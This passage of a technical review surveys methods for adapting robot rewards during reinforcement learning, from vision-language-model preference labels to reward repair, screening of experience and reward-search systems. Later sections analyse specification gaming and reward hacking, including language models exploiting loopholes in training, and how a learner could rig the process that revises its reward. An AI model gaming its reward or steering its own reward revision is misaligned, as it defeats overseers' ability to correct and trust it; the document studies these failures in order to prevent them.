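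Each refit of the reward model makes the rewards in the replay buffer outdated, just as a revised potential does. PEBBLE (Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, 2021) recomputes every stored reward after each refit, so old experience stays useful. This relabelling is simpler than with a changing potential, because each transition has a single score that doesn't have to cancel an earlier one. PEBBLE also lets the robot explore without a task reward at the start, which gives people more varied behaviour to compare.

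Experimenters use people's choices to revise the reward and, unless they keep a separate measure of success, to judge the result as well. The main burden is the time people spend choosing. At ten seconds each, 1,000 comparisons take almost three hours.

### Asking a vision-language model instead

Müller and Kudenko use a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, to make the comparisons. Every 4,000 steps, their program draws 20 pairs of camera images from the robot's experience and sends each pair to the model with a short goal such as "Open a drawer." The model is prompted to describe what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal, then choose the one closer to it. The program fits a score to the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula and uses that score as the changing potential described earlier. A million-step training run needs about 5,000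 comparisons. The two models they use have 16 billion and 8 billion parameters, and each fits on a single graphics card.

Many of the answers were wrong. Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task and asked about every pair in both orders. The larger model was right 59% of the time for pressing a button, 55% for opening a window, and about 48% for opening a drawer or a door. Always choosing the same position would have scored 49.5%. In all four tasks, the model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons. This bias wastes labels more than it misleads the robot, because when the model picks the second image in both orders, each image gets one vote and the fit moves their scores closer together. The smaller model, with a longer prompt, was right 60% to 75% of the time on three simulated kitchen tasks.

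Even so, the potential sped up learning compared with a success-only reward in all five of the main tasks, and slightly in the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance. In this comparison, RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score directly as a reward, interfered with learning in three of the five tasks. The difference fits the theory of policy invariance, since with the potential the success reward still determines which policy is best, and wrong labels mainly slow learning.

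It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the labels. In the door-opening test described earlier, the arm trained with entirely wrong labels eventually did better than the arm trained with the success-only reward. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the potential made exploration more efficient even when it pointed the wrong way. If so, part of the gain would not require a vision-language model, and a comparison with a randomly chosen potential could show how large that part is. More accurate labels did lead to faster learning. The number of labels mattered less, as batches of 10, 20 and 40 comparisons worked about equally well, though batches of 5 were worse.

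### Scoring video with a fixed model

A vision-language model can also score an image directly. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to estimate how much of a task is complete, one to judge whether it is finished, and one to pick which of two frames is closer to the goal. They took 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording in a collection of 24 datasets. They needed no human labels because they labelled each frame by its time in the recording, so a frame 30% of the way through counts as 30% complete. This assumes steady progress, so if an arm spends the first half of a recording reaching for a cup, the labels reach 50% before it touches the cup.

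The scorer stays frozen while the robot trains, so the same images and instruction get the same score throughout, and the reward is not adaptive. A frozen scorer avoids refitting and relabelling, but its main drawback is the time each query takes. The progress model needs about 0.36 seconds, so the program queries it every ten steps and reuses the score in between. Over the 768,000 steps of training, that makes 76,800 queries, which take nearly eight hours if they run one after another. The comparison model writes a short explanation first and takes about seven seconds per query, which would add up to more than six days.

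In simulated manipulation tasks, the progress score raised the success rate from 55.6% to 58.9%, while training with a reward from the simulator's own data gave 60.7%. Wu, Yuan and colleagues trained only one policy with each reward and tested it with five random seeds, so they didn't measure how much results vary between training runs, and a gain of three points could be luck. Adding all three scores together gave 55.3%, lower than any of them alone.

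The fixed progress model was more accurate on attempts by a trained policy, where it put pairs of moments in the right order 93% of the time, than on attempts by the starting policy, where it did so 80% of the time. Wu, Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the trained policy reaching successful states more often. A fixed scorer could still become unreliable in longer training, once the robot starts doing things that the training videos didn't contain. This result is weak evidence about that risk because the policy had improved only slightly.

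They also tested the progress scores on physical robots, but only to choose which recorded attempts a policy should imitate. Success rose in all four tasks, for instance from 28 to 37 out of 60 for opening a drawer. This supports using the scores to select data, but doesn't test them as a reward during training.

### Retraining the scorer on the robot's own attempts

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, replaced progress with the probability that the current attempt will succeed:

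p_t = P(success | what the robot has observed up to time t).

If six out of ten attempts that reach a certain grasp succeed, the correct score for that grasp is 0.6. The score falls if the object slips, but a model trained on the timelines of successful recordings has few examples of things going wrong to learn from.

The scorer, called eVTA₀, is a vision-language model that looks at the five most recent observations. Its training needs only attempts and their outcomes. The final score moves towards the outcome, 1 or 0, and each earlier score moves towards the next one, much as the brick arm's critic learned from its own estimate for the next state. This works because the correct scores satisfy

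E[p_{t+1} | observations up to t] = p_t.

For example, suppose a grasp leads equally often to a good alignment, which scores 0.9, and to a wobble, which scores 0.3. The grasp must then score 0.6, the average of the two. Training the grasp's score on final outcomes would give the same average target but more noise, because an outcome that is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.24, while the next score has a variance of 0.09. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, scores learned step by step rose much more consistently during successful demonstrations than scores learned from final outcomes, but the step-by-step scores predicted the final result slightly less accurately.

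The probability also depends on what the robot will do next. A grasp from which a weak policy succeeds 60% of the time may lead to success 90% of the time with a better one. So even a perfect scorer becomes outdated as the robot learns, which is a more basic reason to retrain it than unfamiliar images. Wu, Wang and colleagues point out that the score is what an ordinary critic would learn if success were the only reward and there were no discounting.

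They use p_t − 1 as the reward. If the reward were p_t, the robot would collect a total of 60 by waiting for 100 steps at a score of 0.6. With p_t − 1, each of those steps brings a penalty of 0.4, and the penalty disappears as success becomes certain. This would create a different problem if a failure could end the episode, because failing quickly might then incur the smallest total penalty, as with the yellow flag under Kwon and colleagues' hybrid reward.

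A separate model measures how closely each failed attempt resembles a success, and the closest ones also get partial credit in the form of a final target above zero. This is reasonable for an arm that merely ran out of time, but it means the score is no longer strictly a probability of success, and a near miss can earn more than an obvious failure.

With the scorer held fixed, training in simulation raised policies' success rates by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points on the four parts of LIBERO. On the longest tasks the gain was 10.8 points, while a success-only reward lowered the success rate by 1.4 points. Training used 6,400 episodes for each reward, not counting the 1,600 attempts on which the scorer had already trained.

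The adaptive version is called RL with Evolving Rewards, or RLER. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested it on a physical arm with two cameras. One task was to pick up a carrot from a moving conveyor and put it on a plate, and the other was to stack one shuttlecock on another. The starting policies had learned from 20 demonstrations of the carrot task and 60 of the shuttlecock task, so "demonstration-free" applies only to the reward.

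In its first round, RLER collected 50 attempts by the starting policy, trained the scorer on them and then improved the policy. In the second, it collected 50 attempts by the improved policy, updated the scorer and improved the policy again. The comparison version trained a fixed scorer once on all 100 attempts, then used it to train the starting policy. RLER made 30 passes over the 50 attempts in each round, and the comparison version made 30 passes over all 100, so both used the same amount of data and training.

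The table shows successes out of total trials. In the changed conditions, objects were farther away, rotated, moved or a different colour.

| Policy | Carrot, familiar | Carrot, changed | Shuttlecock, familiar | Shuttlecock, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 24/25 | 8/25 | 21/30 | 9/20 |
| RLER, round 1 | 25/25 | 10/25 | 26/30 | 12/20 |
| RLER, round 2 | 25/25 | 17/25 | 27/30 | 16/20 |
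| Fixed scorer | 24/25 | 12/25 | 26/30 | 13/20 |

Over both tasks, RLER raised total successes from 62 to 85 out of 100, an improvement too large to be chance. The fixed scorer reached 75. If the two methods were equally good, a gap of at least ten successes would appear about 11% of the time (a two-sided exact test), so the evidence for adapting the scorer is only suggestive. Most of the difference under changed conditions came from objects in new places. With the carrot near the edge of the arm's reach, RLER succeeded in five out of five trials and the fixed scorer in one. With the shuttlecock in a new position, RLER succeeded in seven out of ten trials and the fixed scorer in four. With a new colour, every policy succeeded in nine out of ten.

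Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from adapting the reward. But RLER also improved the policy in two steps, the second using attempts by the better policy, and their experiment can't separate the two effects. Training a policy in the same two steps with the scorer frozen after the first would separate them. On the other hand, half of the fixed scorer's data came from the policy RLER had already improved, so a designer who never ran the loop would have had less useful data.

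The revision needs fairly few labels, one verdict for each of 100 attempts per task. Those verdicts are also the criterion, and someone or something has to supply them reliably. Running the physical robot and retraining a model with four billion parameters probably take more resources than the labeling.

### Rewriting the reward as code

A person can read and check a reward written as a program, unlike one computed by a neural network. Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues showed in 2023, with a system called Eureka, that a language model can write such programs and improve them. The model receives a description of the task and writes several candidate reward functions. The system trains a separate policy with each candidate, then reports how well each policy did the task and how the individual reward terms changed during training. The model uses these statistics to write the next set of candidates.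 For example, if a term for touching an object stayed at zero throughout training, the model might increase the distance at which that term starts to give reward.

This automates the routine of training, editing and training again. The reward changes only between complete training runs, so each policy trains on a single reward. There are no old rewards to relabel and the critic never has to adjust to a new one, but nearly everything a discarded policy learned is lost. RLER falls in between, since it revises the reward between rounds but keeps improving the same policy.

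Training a policy for every candidate reward function takes a lot of computation. CARD, a 2025 system, first tests whether each new reward function ranks stored trajectories sensibly, and trains policies only with those that pass. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on tests that need little computation. A language model writes eight reward functions for a simulated robot that crosses a square 12 metres wide among up to 20 moving people.

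EvoNav scores reward functions for the first ten generations without training any policies. It uses 100 recorded scenarios, each with ten robot trajectories. It ranks the trajectories by simple rules that put success first, and measures how closely each reward function reproduces that ranking. The language model then alters the functions or combines two good ones. Over the next 16 rounds, EvoNav trains a small policy with each candidate reward function for 8,000 steps, and the language model edits the function's code based on measures such as success rate, travel time and distance from people. The last three rounds use full training runs of 10 million steps.

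When people sometimes changed direction, the robot reached its goal 93.2% of the time, compared with 91.4% for CARD, 86.7% for Eureka and 89.4% for a hand-written reward. Collisions fell from 7.9% with the hand-written reward to 4.5%. But the share of time the robot spent in places where people were about to walk rose from 4.2% to 7.7%, and from 3.1% to 8.9% when people behaved predictably. The language model saw this measure during the search and decided how to weigh it against the others in the final ranking. The resulting rewards favoured arriving without a collision over giving people room. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the designer cares about pedestrians' comfort as well as their safety.

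The final rounds, which used the most computation, lowered collisions from 5.9% to 4.5% but raised timeouts from 1.4% to 2.3%, so the success rate hardly changed. EvoNav used 9.2 hours of graphics-card time, compared with 36 for CARD. It used ten times as much language-model text as CARD, but this cost only 21 cents. Zhao and colleagues write that only a small subset of candidates reaches full training, yet their algorithm fully trains all eight in each of the last three rounds, for a total of 24 runs. The saving in graphics-card time would therefore depend heavily on which description is correct.

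Their starting function also shows that readable code lets a reader find an error quickly, without training anything. Its intermediate reward is meant to encourage progress towards the goal, but the formula, as printed, takes the robot's previous distance from its starting point and subtracts the length of its last step. A robot that walked away from the start in the wrong direction would also earn this reward. The function does give a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, and later versions may have corrected the formula.

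### Choosing among rewards while policies train

Eureka gives every candidate reward a full training run, even when one is clearly failing. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) instead selects which candidates to train further while training is under way. A language model can supply the candidates, and each has its own policy. At every step, the program picks a candidate, trains its policy a little further and measures that policy by the task reward. At the end, it keeps the policy with the highest task reward.

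Early results can mislead. One reward might bring a robot quickly to a score of 0.6 and then stop helping, while another takes longer and reaches 0.9. A program that always picks the current leader may never find the better reward, but dividing training time equally between the two wastes half of it. ORSO can use several selection rules. The one with a theoretical guarantee tracks each candidate's *regret*, the total amount by which its policies have fallen short of the best possible score, and chooses which candidate to train next to keep the totals as equal as possible. If a poor reward falls short by 0.5 each time and a good one by 0.1, the poor one reaches a total of 1 after two turns and the good one after ten, so the good reward gets five times as much training.

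Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting regret is comparable to that of training on the best candidate alone. The proof assumes that, after any equal number of turns, the best candidate's cumulative score is at least as high as every other candidate's. It therefore doesn't cover the misleading case just described, where the best candidate starts behind, though the rule may still handle such cases in practice.

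The tests of ORSO covered six simulated tasks, including a humanoid that has to run and two robot hands. With the same amount of simulated experience, ORSO found rewards that performed 56% better on average than those from methods such as Eureka. On average, its policies matched those trained with rewards written by experts, using as little as an eighth of the computing. For example, suppose 16 candidate rewards would each need 10 million steps of training, or 160 million in total. With an eighth of that, 20 million, ORSO could try each candidate for half a million steps and finish training the best one, with 2.5 million steps left.

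Zhang and colleagues' ORSO algorithm changes how much training each reward gets, but not the rewards themselves, so each critic learns from one consistent reward and no data needs relabeling. However, the policies can't share what they have learned. If one reward is good for teaching a humanoid to stand and another for teaching it to run, ORSO has to choose between them. A method that revises the reward within a single run could use one and then the other.

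## Does revising the reward reduce specification gaming?

A robot can do better at its task after a reward revision and still have ways to game the reward. Most methods for adapting rewards aim for faster learning or a higher success rate, and any effect on gaming is a by-product. There is a good argument that revision should reduce gaming, provided that whoever or whatever judges the revisions can recognise it. If the judge misses it, revision can make gaming worse.

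### Why a reward may need correcting during training

A policy has to discover an exploit during training. Popov and colleagues' robot arm could flip bricks only after it had learned to reach and push them, so a designer who watched the first hour of training would have seen nothing wrong. A fixed reward keeps reinforcing the exploit from the moment the robot finds it, but revising the reward during training can stop this.

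In 2017 Christiano and colleagues tested part of this argument by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. A program judged the comparisons using the game's true reward. The reward model captured only part of that reward, and agents that maximised it behaved strangely. In Pong, a video game of table tennis, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally went on indefinitely. Comparisons made at the start were unlikely to include endless rallies, because untrained agents can't keep the ball in play for long.

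This result supports judging behaviour as it changes during training. It doesn't show that an adaptive reward is better than a well-written fixed one, because both versions of the experiment learned their reward from comparisons.

### Repairing a faulty reward

Designers often have a reward that is mostly right, and then learning a new one from scratch wastes what they know. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and learn a correction to it:

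R_new(s, a, s′) = R_designer(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

The correction g is a neural network that starts at zero. Their method, preference-based reward repair or PBRR, also needs a comparison policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record k attempts by that policy and k attempts by the comparison policy.
3. Ask which attempt is better in each of the k² pairs that contain one of each.
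4. Refit g to all the answers collected so far.

The refit uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but comparisons alone don't determine which attempt's score to correct. Suppose the designer's reward gives 10 to an attempt that games the task and 6 to an honest one, and a person prefers the honest attempt. The formula gives that choice a probability of only 1.8%. Either lowering the gaming attempt's score to 5 or raising the honest attempt's score to 11 increases the probability to 73%.

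PBRR favours lowering the score of the gaming attempt over raising the score of the preferred one. When the designer's reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method adds a penalty proportional to the square of the correction, g², for the preferred attempt only. Adding 5 to the preferred attempt's score is therefore penalised, but subtracting 5 from the other attempt's score isn't. When the designer's reward ranks a pair correctly, the penalty covers both attempts, which discourages any correction. Both penalties weaken as the program collects more correctly ranked pairs, so the correction can still raise a reward that was too low.

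The direction matters because the comparison policy is usually mediocre. In a small grid where an agent should water all the tomatoes, the comparison policy visited only three of them. Without the penalties, the refit gave high rewards to whatever that policy did. The agent then copied the policy and never explored the rest of the grid.

### What the repairs achieved

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks with rewards that were known to go wrong.

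| Task | Designer's reward | Resulting behaviour | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | Average speed of all vehicles | Automated cars block the slip road so that nobody can join | 361 |
| Insulin for diabetes | Low cost of treatment | The patient's health suffers | 1,521 |
| Pandemic rules | Health and the economy, but not the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns continue when infections are low | 6,241 |
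| Watering tomatoes | Tomatoes that look watered | The agent stays at a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered | 361 |

The experiments compared PBRR with five other methods. One kept the designer's reward and held the policy close to the comparison policy. Two learned a reward from scratch, one with such a constraint and one without. The other two learned a correction, as PBRR does, but without PBRR's penalties. Each method's score was its return under the intended reward, which the experimenters knew because they had written it.

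PBRR's policies ended up better than the comparison policy in all four tasks. Over nine training runs per method, PBRR did significantly better than every other method in at least one round of the insulin, pandemic and tomato tasks. No other method did significantly better than PBRR in any task after the comparisons began. Requiring a significant lead in only one round is a lenient test, because each extra round is another chance of a lucky result. But PBRR's average, after dropping the two best and two worst runs, was at least as high as every other method's in every round from the second onwards.

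The result is weakest in the traffic task, the closest of the four to robotics. PBRR did not significantly outperform every other method there, and a reward learned from scratch did about as well as PBRR after two rounds.

The choice of which attempts to compare mattered as much as the penalties. One alternative, based on a 2025 method by Cao and colleagues, compared only attempts by the policy being trained. In the tomato grid, that policy headed for the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. The reward model learned from the comparisons that those three tomatoes were good, so the agent kept returning to the same corner. Cao and colleagues' method had worked well on robot arms. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect this was because the rewards in those tasks already led the arms to make real progress, so the arms' attempts differed in useful ways.

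A randomly initialised comparison policy worked nearly as well as a good one, because its behaviour still contrasted with the gaming. PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task when a random neural network replaced the designer's reward, so that reward does have to contain some information.

A program, not people, made every judgement in these experiments. It based them on the intended reward, with random errors that were more common when two attempts were close in quality. PBRR performed worse in the tomato task when the program made more errors, so that a pair it had judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time. Human judgements would also take longer. At ten seconds each, 361 comparisons would take an hour and 6,241 would take more than 17 hours, and a person could hardly judge months of pandemic policy in ten seconds. However, the pandemic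 comparisons involve only 158 separate attempts, so someone who judged consistently could rank them with about 1,000 comparisons and infer the rest.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that if the judgements contain no errors and cover every possible pair of attempts, then once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the comparison policy. This is a very weak guarantee when the comparison policy is random. The repair can also stop too early. Suppose the designer's reward gives options A, B, C and D the values 10, 8, 3 and 5, but D is really the best, followed by B, C and A. The comparison policy always chooses C. The first comparison pushes A below C, and the agent switches to B. B then beats C, as the designer's reward predicted, so the reward is not corrected further and the agent never tries D.

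PBRR revises the reward only between training runs. Each round started again from the comparison policy in three of the tasks and from a random network in the tomato task, so the method automates the old routine of training a policy, editing the reward and training again. The results show that judgements of a trained policy can be used to remove an exploit, but not that the same correction would work if the reward changed while a robot was still learning.

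### When the measure of success is wrong

An update rule is also an optimiser, because it searches for rewards that score well on the reference criterion. The robot then learns behaviour that scores well on those rewards. If the criterion contains an error, both processes can favour behaviour that exploits it.

Suppose a robotic arm has to place a part in a tray. A scale under the tray registers a success whenever it reads more than 200 grams. The reward includes a term for pressing down, with weight w, because a light push helps seat the part. But the scale also registers a success when the gripper presses on the empty tray.

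Suppose that placing the part earns a training reward of 1 and pressing the empty tray earns 3w. The designer sets w to 0.2, so pressing earns 0.6. The arm learns to place the part and succeeds in 60% of attempts. A tuning program then tries w = 0.4. Pressing now earns 1.2, so the arm learns to do that instead, and the scale registers a success in 95% of attempts. The program keeps w = 0.4 because 95% is higher than 60%.

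| Weight w | Reward for placing | Reward for pressing | Reported success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 95% | 0% |

The faulty scale did no harm under the designer's weight, because that weight didn't favour pressing on an empty tray. The tuner changed the weight so that it did. If w = 0.6 makes the arm press more reliably and raises reported success to 99%, the tuner will increase the weight again. The arm only learns whatever the current weights favour, and isn't trying to influence the tuner here.

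Changing the starting weights wouldn't solve the problem, because the tuner would still search for a high reading on the scale. A check whose results aren't fed to the tuner is more useful, such as having a person watch videos of a sample of the reported successes. One video is enough to reveal the fault if every reported success is false. But if only 5% are false, a sample of 20 videos will contain no false ones about 36% of the time, so a reviewer can easily miss gaming that has just begun.

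A revision can open a new loophole even when the criterion is sound. In the tomato task, one method learned its reward from scratch and refitted it as new comparisons arrived. By 1,800 comparisons, the data included many cases in which visiting more tomatoes was better, so the method rewarded every step onto a tomato square. The intended reward counted only the first visit to each tomato. The agent therefore stayed on one tomato and collected the reward repeatedly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that this method's performance rose and fell as comparisons accumulated, so a designer who stopped at the wrong round could have ended up with a worse policy than a few rounds earlier.

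People who revise rewards by hand run a similar risk. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Serena Booth and colleagues combined computer experiments with a study of experienced practitioners who wrote rewards for a small task. They found that designers can overfit a reward to a particular learning algorithm and its settings. The designer keeps editing the reward until that algorithm does well, so the final version partly compensates for the algorithm's weaknesses. A different algorithm may do badly with it, even if another reward would have suited that algorithm well.

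Booth and colleagues also found that experts tended to set rewards by judging how good each action was in each situation, but a reinforcement learner maximises the sum of rewards over time. Some of the resulting reward functions favoured the wrong behaviour even when each individual value looked sensible. An automatic tuner doesn't have to judge single actions, because it can measure whole attempts. But it can overfit as a person can, and it can try many more reward functions in a day.

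### How long to wait between revisions

The case for revising the reward depends on the designer correcting it before the robot has settled into an exploit. In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents of different strengths on faulty rewards, including some for traffic, insulin and pandemic control. Stronger agents often earned more training reward and less intended reward. In some cases the intended reward fell sharply once the agents passed a certain level of ability, so a designer who tested only weaker agents would have had little warning of the drop.

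The interval between checks matters because an exploit can spread quickly during training. Suppose a robot uses an exploit in 1% of its attempts, and the odds of using it, initially 1 to 99, double every 1,000 training updates. The rate rises to about 4% after 2,000 updates and about 91% after 10,000. A program that checks every 10,000 updates could therefore miss the exploit at one check and find it in most attempts at the next. Someone who inspects 50 attempts has a 39% chance of seeing the exploit at least once when the rate is 1%, and an 86% chance when it is 4%.

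Some recent evidence comes from language models, which also game their rewards. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) analysed 325 training runs on programming problems that contained known loopholes. It defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited a loophole. Models that hacked more before training did not always reach that point sooner. The onset varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem, and also between runs with identical settings. Developers of language models do refit their reward models during training. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described roughly weekly updates with new human feedback, but these were mainly meant to improve the model's answers and the data, not to test whether updates prevent hacking.

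If robots behave similarly, a timetable based on one training run may not suit the next. A designer could instead inspect behaviour often and revise the reward only when an inspection finds a problem. Inspecting a policy doesn't disturb its training, but each revision gives the critic new values to learn, and longer intervals between updates helped in Kwon and colleagues' feasible tasks. Bahrpeyma describes the relation between the speed of adaptation and the stability of the learner as unresolved.

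Stopping the revisions is also risky, because the robot may keep improving afterwards. In the insulin task, one of PBRR's repaired rewards eventually led to worse results when a policy trained on it for much longer than the policies used during the repair.

### Searching for failures in advance

A designer can also look for a reward's failures before the robot encounters them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) treats the designer's reward as evidence about the intended reward rather than as its definition. Because the designer has checked the reward only in certain situations, the method assumes that it leads to good behaviour there and leaves open whether it does elsewhere.

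Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote, w* the weights that express what the designer wants, and M₁ to Mₙ the situations the designer has considered. The program assumes that

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β Σᵢ R_w*(path planned with w̃ in Mᵢ)).

Under this formula, a designer is more likely to write weights that produce paths that score well under the intended reward in the situations at hand. β represents how careful the designer is. The program applies the formula in reverse to work out which intended rewards are plausible.

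For example, suppose the program considers two possible designers of a self-driving car, one who cares little about distance from obstacles and one who cares a lot. On an empty road the car takes the same path in either case, so the designer's weights don't help the program tell which designer is the real one. On a road with a narrow gap between traffic cones, the current weights make the car drive through the gap, a path worth 5 to the first designer and 3 to the second. Suppose the real designer sees this and leaves the weights alone. With β = 1, and ignoring a normalising factor, the odds of the first designer over the second then rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The road with the gap is therefore a much more informative test.

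The program estimates how much the designer's response to each situation would reduce its uncertainty, and chooses the situation with the largest expected reduction. The designer looks at the car's planned path and revises the weights if necessary, and then the process repeats. In He and Dragan's test, a simulated car had to merge into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and cones. Its reward had six terms, including speed, distance from other cars and steering effort. With simulated designers, the program's choices led to better behaviour in new situations than choosing at random or choosing the most crowded roads. Some of the most useful situations looked easy, such as a fairly empty road with only two other vehicles, where the car crashed.

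They also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The resulting rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, in new situations than rewards designed with the other two selection methods. The proposed situations also included near misses that broke none of the seven rules used to count violations, so a tuner relying on that count would have treated those drives as faultless.

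This approach depends on a planner that can work out what the car would do under any candidate reward. With such a planner, an exploit can show up as soon as someone writes the faulty reward, without any training. A robot that uses reinforcement learning would need a new training run for every combination of candidate reward and situation. He and Dragan call a direct version of this intractable and leave combining the approach efficiently with reinforcement learning as an open problem. The program also needs a collection of situations that resembles those the robot will meet. If the collection has no wet roads, the program can't detect that the reward fails on them.

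### Screening what the robot learns from

Opryshko and colleagues leave the reward as it is and control which experiences the robot learns from. Their method, modification-considering value learning or MCVL, suits robots that train from a replay buffer. It starts with experience that contains no gaming and uses it to train a reward model and a critic. When a new transition arrives with a reward far from what the model predicted, the program works out what learning from it would do:

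1. Copy the current networks twice.
2. Train one copy with the new transition and one without it, for the same number of updates.
3. Run both resulting policies from the same starting states, in a simulator or a learned model of the environment.
4. Add the transition to the buffer only if the policy that learned from it scores at least as well.

The score comes from the robot's present reward model and critic, which stay frozen during the comparison:

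Score = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where each r̂ is a predicted reward and Q is the critic's estimate of everything after step n.

One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A simulated sensor fault added a bonus whenever the runner moved fast with its front end close to the ground. The bonus was one unit for each millimetre the front tip's height was below zero, starting at 230 millimetres, so it was always at least 230. Running at the minimum speed that triggers the fault gave a reward of about 6 per step. Random movement rarely triggers the fault, so the early reward model did not reflect the bonus. A policy trained to seek the bonus therefore scored worse than one that simply ran, and the program rejected the transition.

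Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on three simulated robots and four small grids, with ten training runs for each. Ordinary learners gamed the faulty rewards. MCVL did about as well on the intended objective as a learner trained on the intended reward. On the simulated robots, MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as an ordinary learner.

Checking after every training update did not reliably prevent gaming. By the time an exploit changes the policy, the critic already assigns it a high value, and the reward model has learned to predict the extra reward. The exploit then receives a high score, because the score is based on those two networks. An update rule that uses the robot's own critic as its criterion could fail for the same reason. MCVL avoids this problem by testing each suspicious experience before either network learns from it.

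If MCVL's score for every policy is within ε of that policy's true return under the intended reward, the method is also guaranteed to reject any transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. With ε = 5, a harmful change could look 5 points better than it is while the alternative looks 5 points worse, so MCVL is certain to reject the change only if it loses more than 10 points. A less accurate score weakens the guarantee, and nobody can measure ε without knowing the intended reward.

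A much simpler defence did almost as well as MCVL. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the initial training and let the learner continue training on its predictions, without screening. This matched training on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks, including all three simulated robots, though it was somewhat less reliable on two of the robots. With the frozen model, three of ten HalfCheetah runs ended below the worst run that used the intended reward, compared with one of ten for MCVL. In one run with Ant, a four-legged robot, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model. The frozen model failed badly in a grid task where the penalty for entering a forbidden square depended on whether a supervisor was present.

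These results complicate the case for revising the reward. When the reward signal is faulty but the early experience is clean, freezing the reward model is safer than continuing to update it, because an updated model will learn to predict the false bonus. But when the fault is in the original reward, as in the traffic task, freezing preserves the mistake. MCVL can't help in that case either because, as Opryshko and colleagues point out, a reward model that has already learned a misguided bonus will give high scores to policies that pursue it.

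MCVL would also be hard to combine with an adaptive reward. When an update rule raises a stage bonus from 1 to 101, the robot's next reward is far from what the reward model predicted, just as it would be after a sensor fault. MCVL might therefore reject the experience that the designer wanted the robot to learn from. The designer could retrain the reward model after each approved revision, but the screening would then miss any faults that the revision introduced.

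### Counting how often robots game their rewards

Several of the robot studies already described compare an adaptive reward with a fixed one, including those by Kwon, Freitag, Xie, Wang and their colleagues. They report success rates, task rewards or tracking errors, but none compares how often robots gamed the two rewards. A higher success rate is at best indirect evidence of less gaming, since a robot can fail without gaming anything and may also be able to game the detector that counts successes.

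PBRR comes closer to answering this question, because it measures the intended return and starts from rewards that agents are known to game. It shows that a revised reward can lead to much better behaviour than the faulty original. But its four tasks include no robot arm or legged robot, and because it starts from faulty rewards, it can't show how often revision would damage a sound one. The tray example shows that such damage is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

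In a direct test, experimenters would train the same robot many times with each kind of reward, keeping the total amount of training equal, and people who didn't know which reward was used would look for gaming in the final behaviour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in gaming from 20% of runs to 10%, at a 5% significance level, they would need about 200 training runs for each kind of reward. Most studies of adaptive rewards have between three and 20.

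## Could a robot gain by influencing how its reward is revised?

The arm in the tray example influenced its own reward only by accident. But whenever an update rule responds to a robot's behaviour, that behaviour affects the robot's later rewards. A learner that took this into account could do badly now to get more reward later.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* when a learner can gain by influencing how its reward is revised. Whether a robot would find this opportunity in ordinary training depends on how far ahead the training counts rewards.

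### Asking a parent for career advice

A *history* is the complete record of a learner's actions and observations. Armstrong and colleagues define a reward-learning process as a rule that assigns a probability P(R | h) to every possible reward function R after each history h. The definition covers both a reward model fitted to people's comparisons and a program that raises a stage bonus after failures.

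Such a process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the learner can discover but not change. If μ stands for the environment, then

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The learner's actions affect how much it learns about μ, but not which reward goes with μ. A weaker condition is that the process be *unriggable*, meaning that the average final reward function is the same for every policy. If some policies shift that average, the process is *riggable*.

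In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Success as a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward, and success as a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor reward. If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals a fact, and the process of learning the reward is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable, because the child can choose whom to ask and get 10 instead of 1 by asking the mother.

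Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of whom to ask determines the reward.

A riggable process can lead a learner to act against every reward it might end up with. Suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point under both rewards. The child with the disagreeing parents still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, even though asking her is worse whether the child becomes a banker or a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. They also prove that any riggable process would lead to such a sacrifice if its possible reward functions were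 replaced with suitable others, so the weakness comes from the structure of the process.

### Manipulation without rigging

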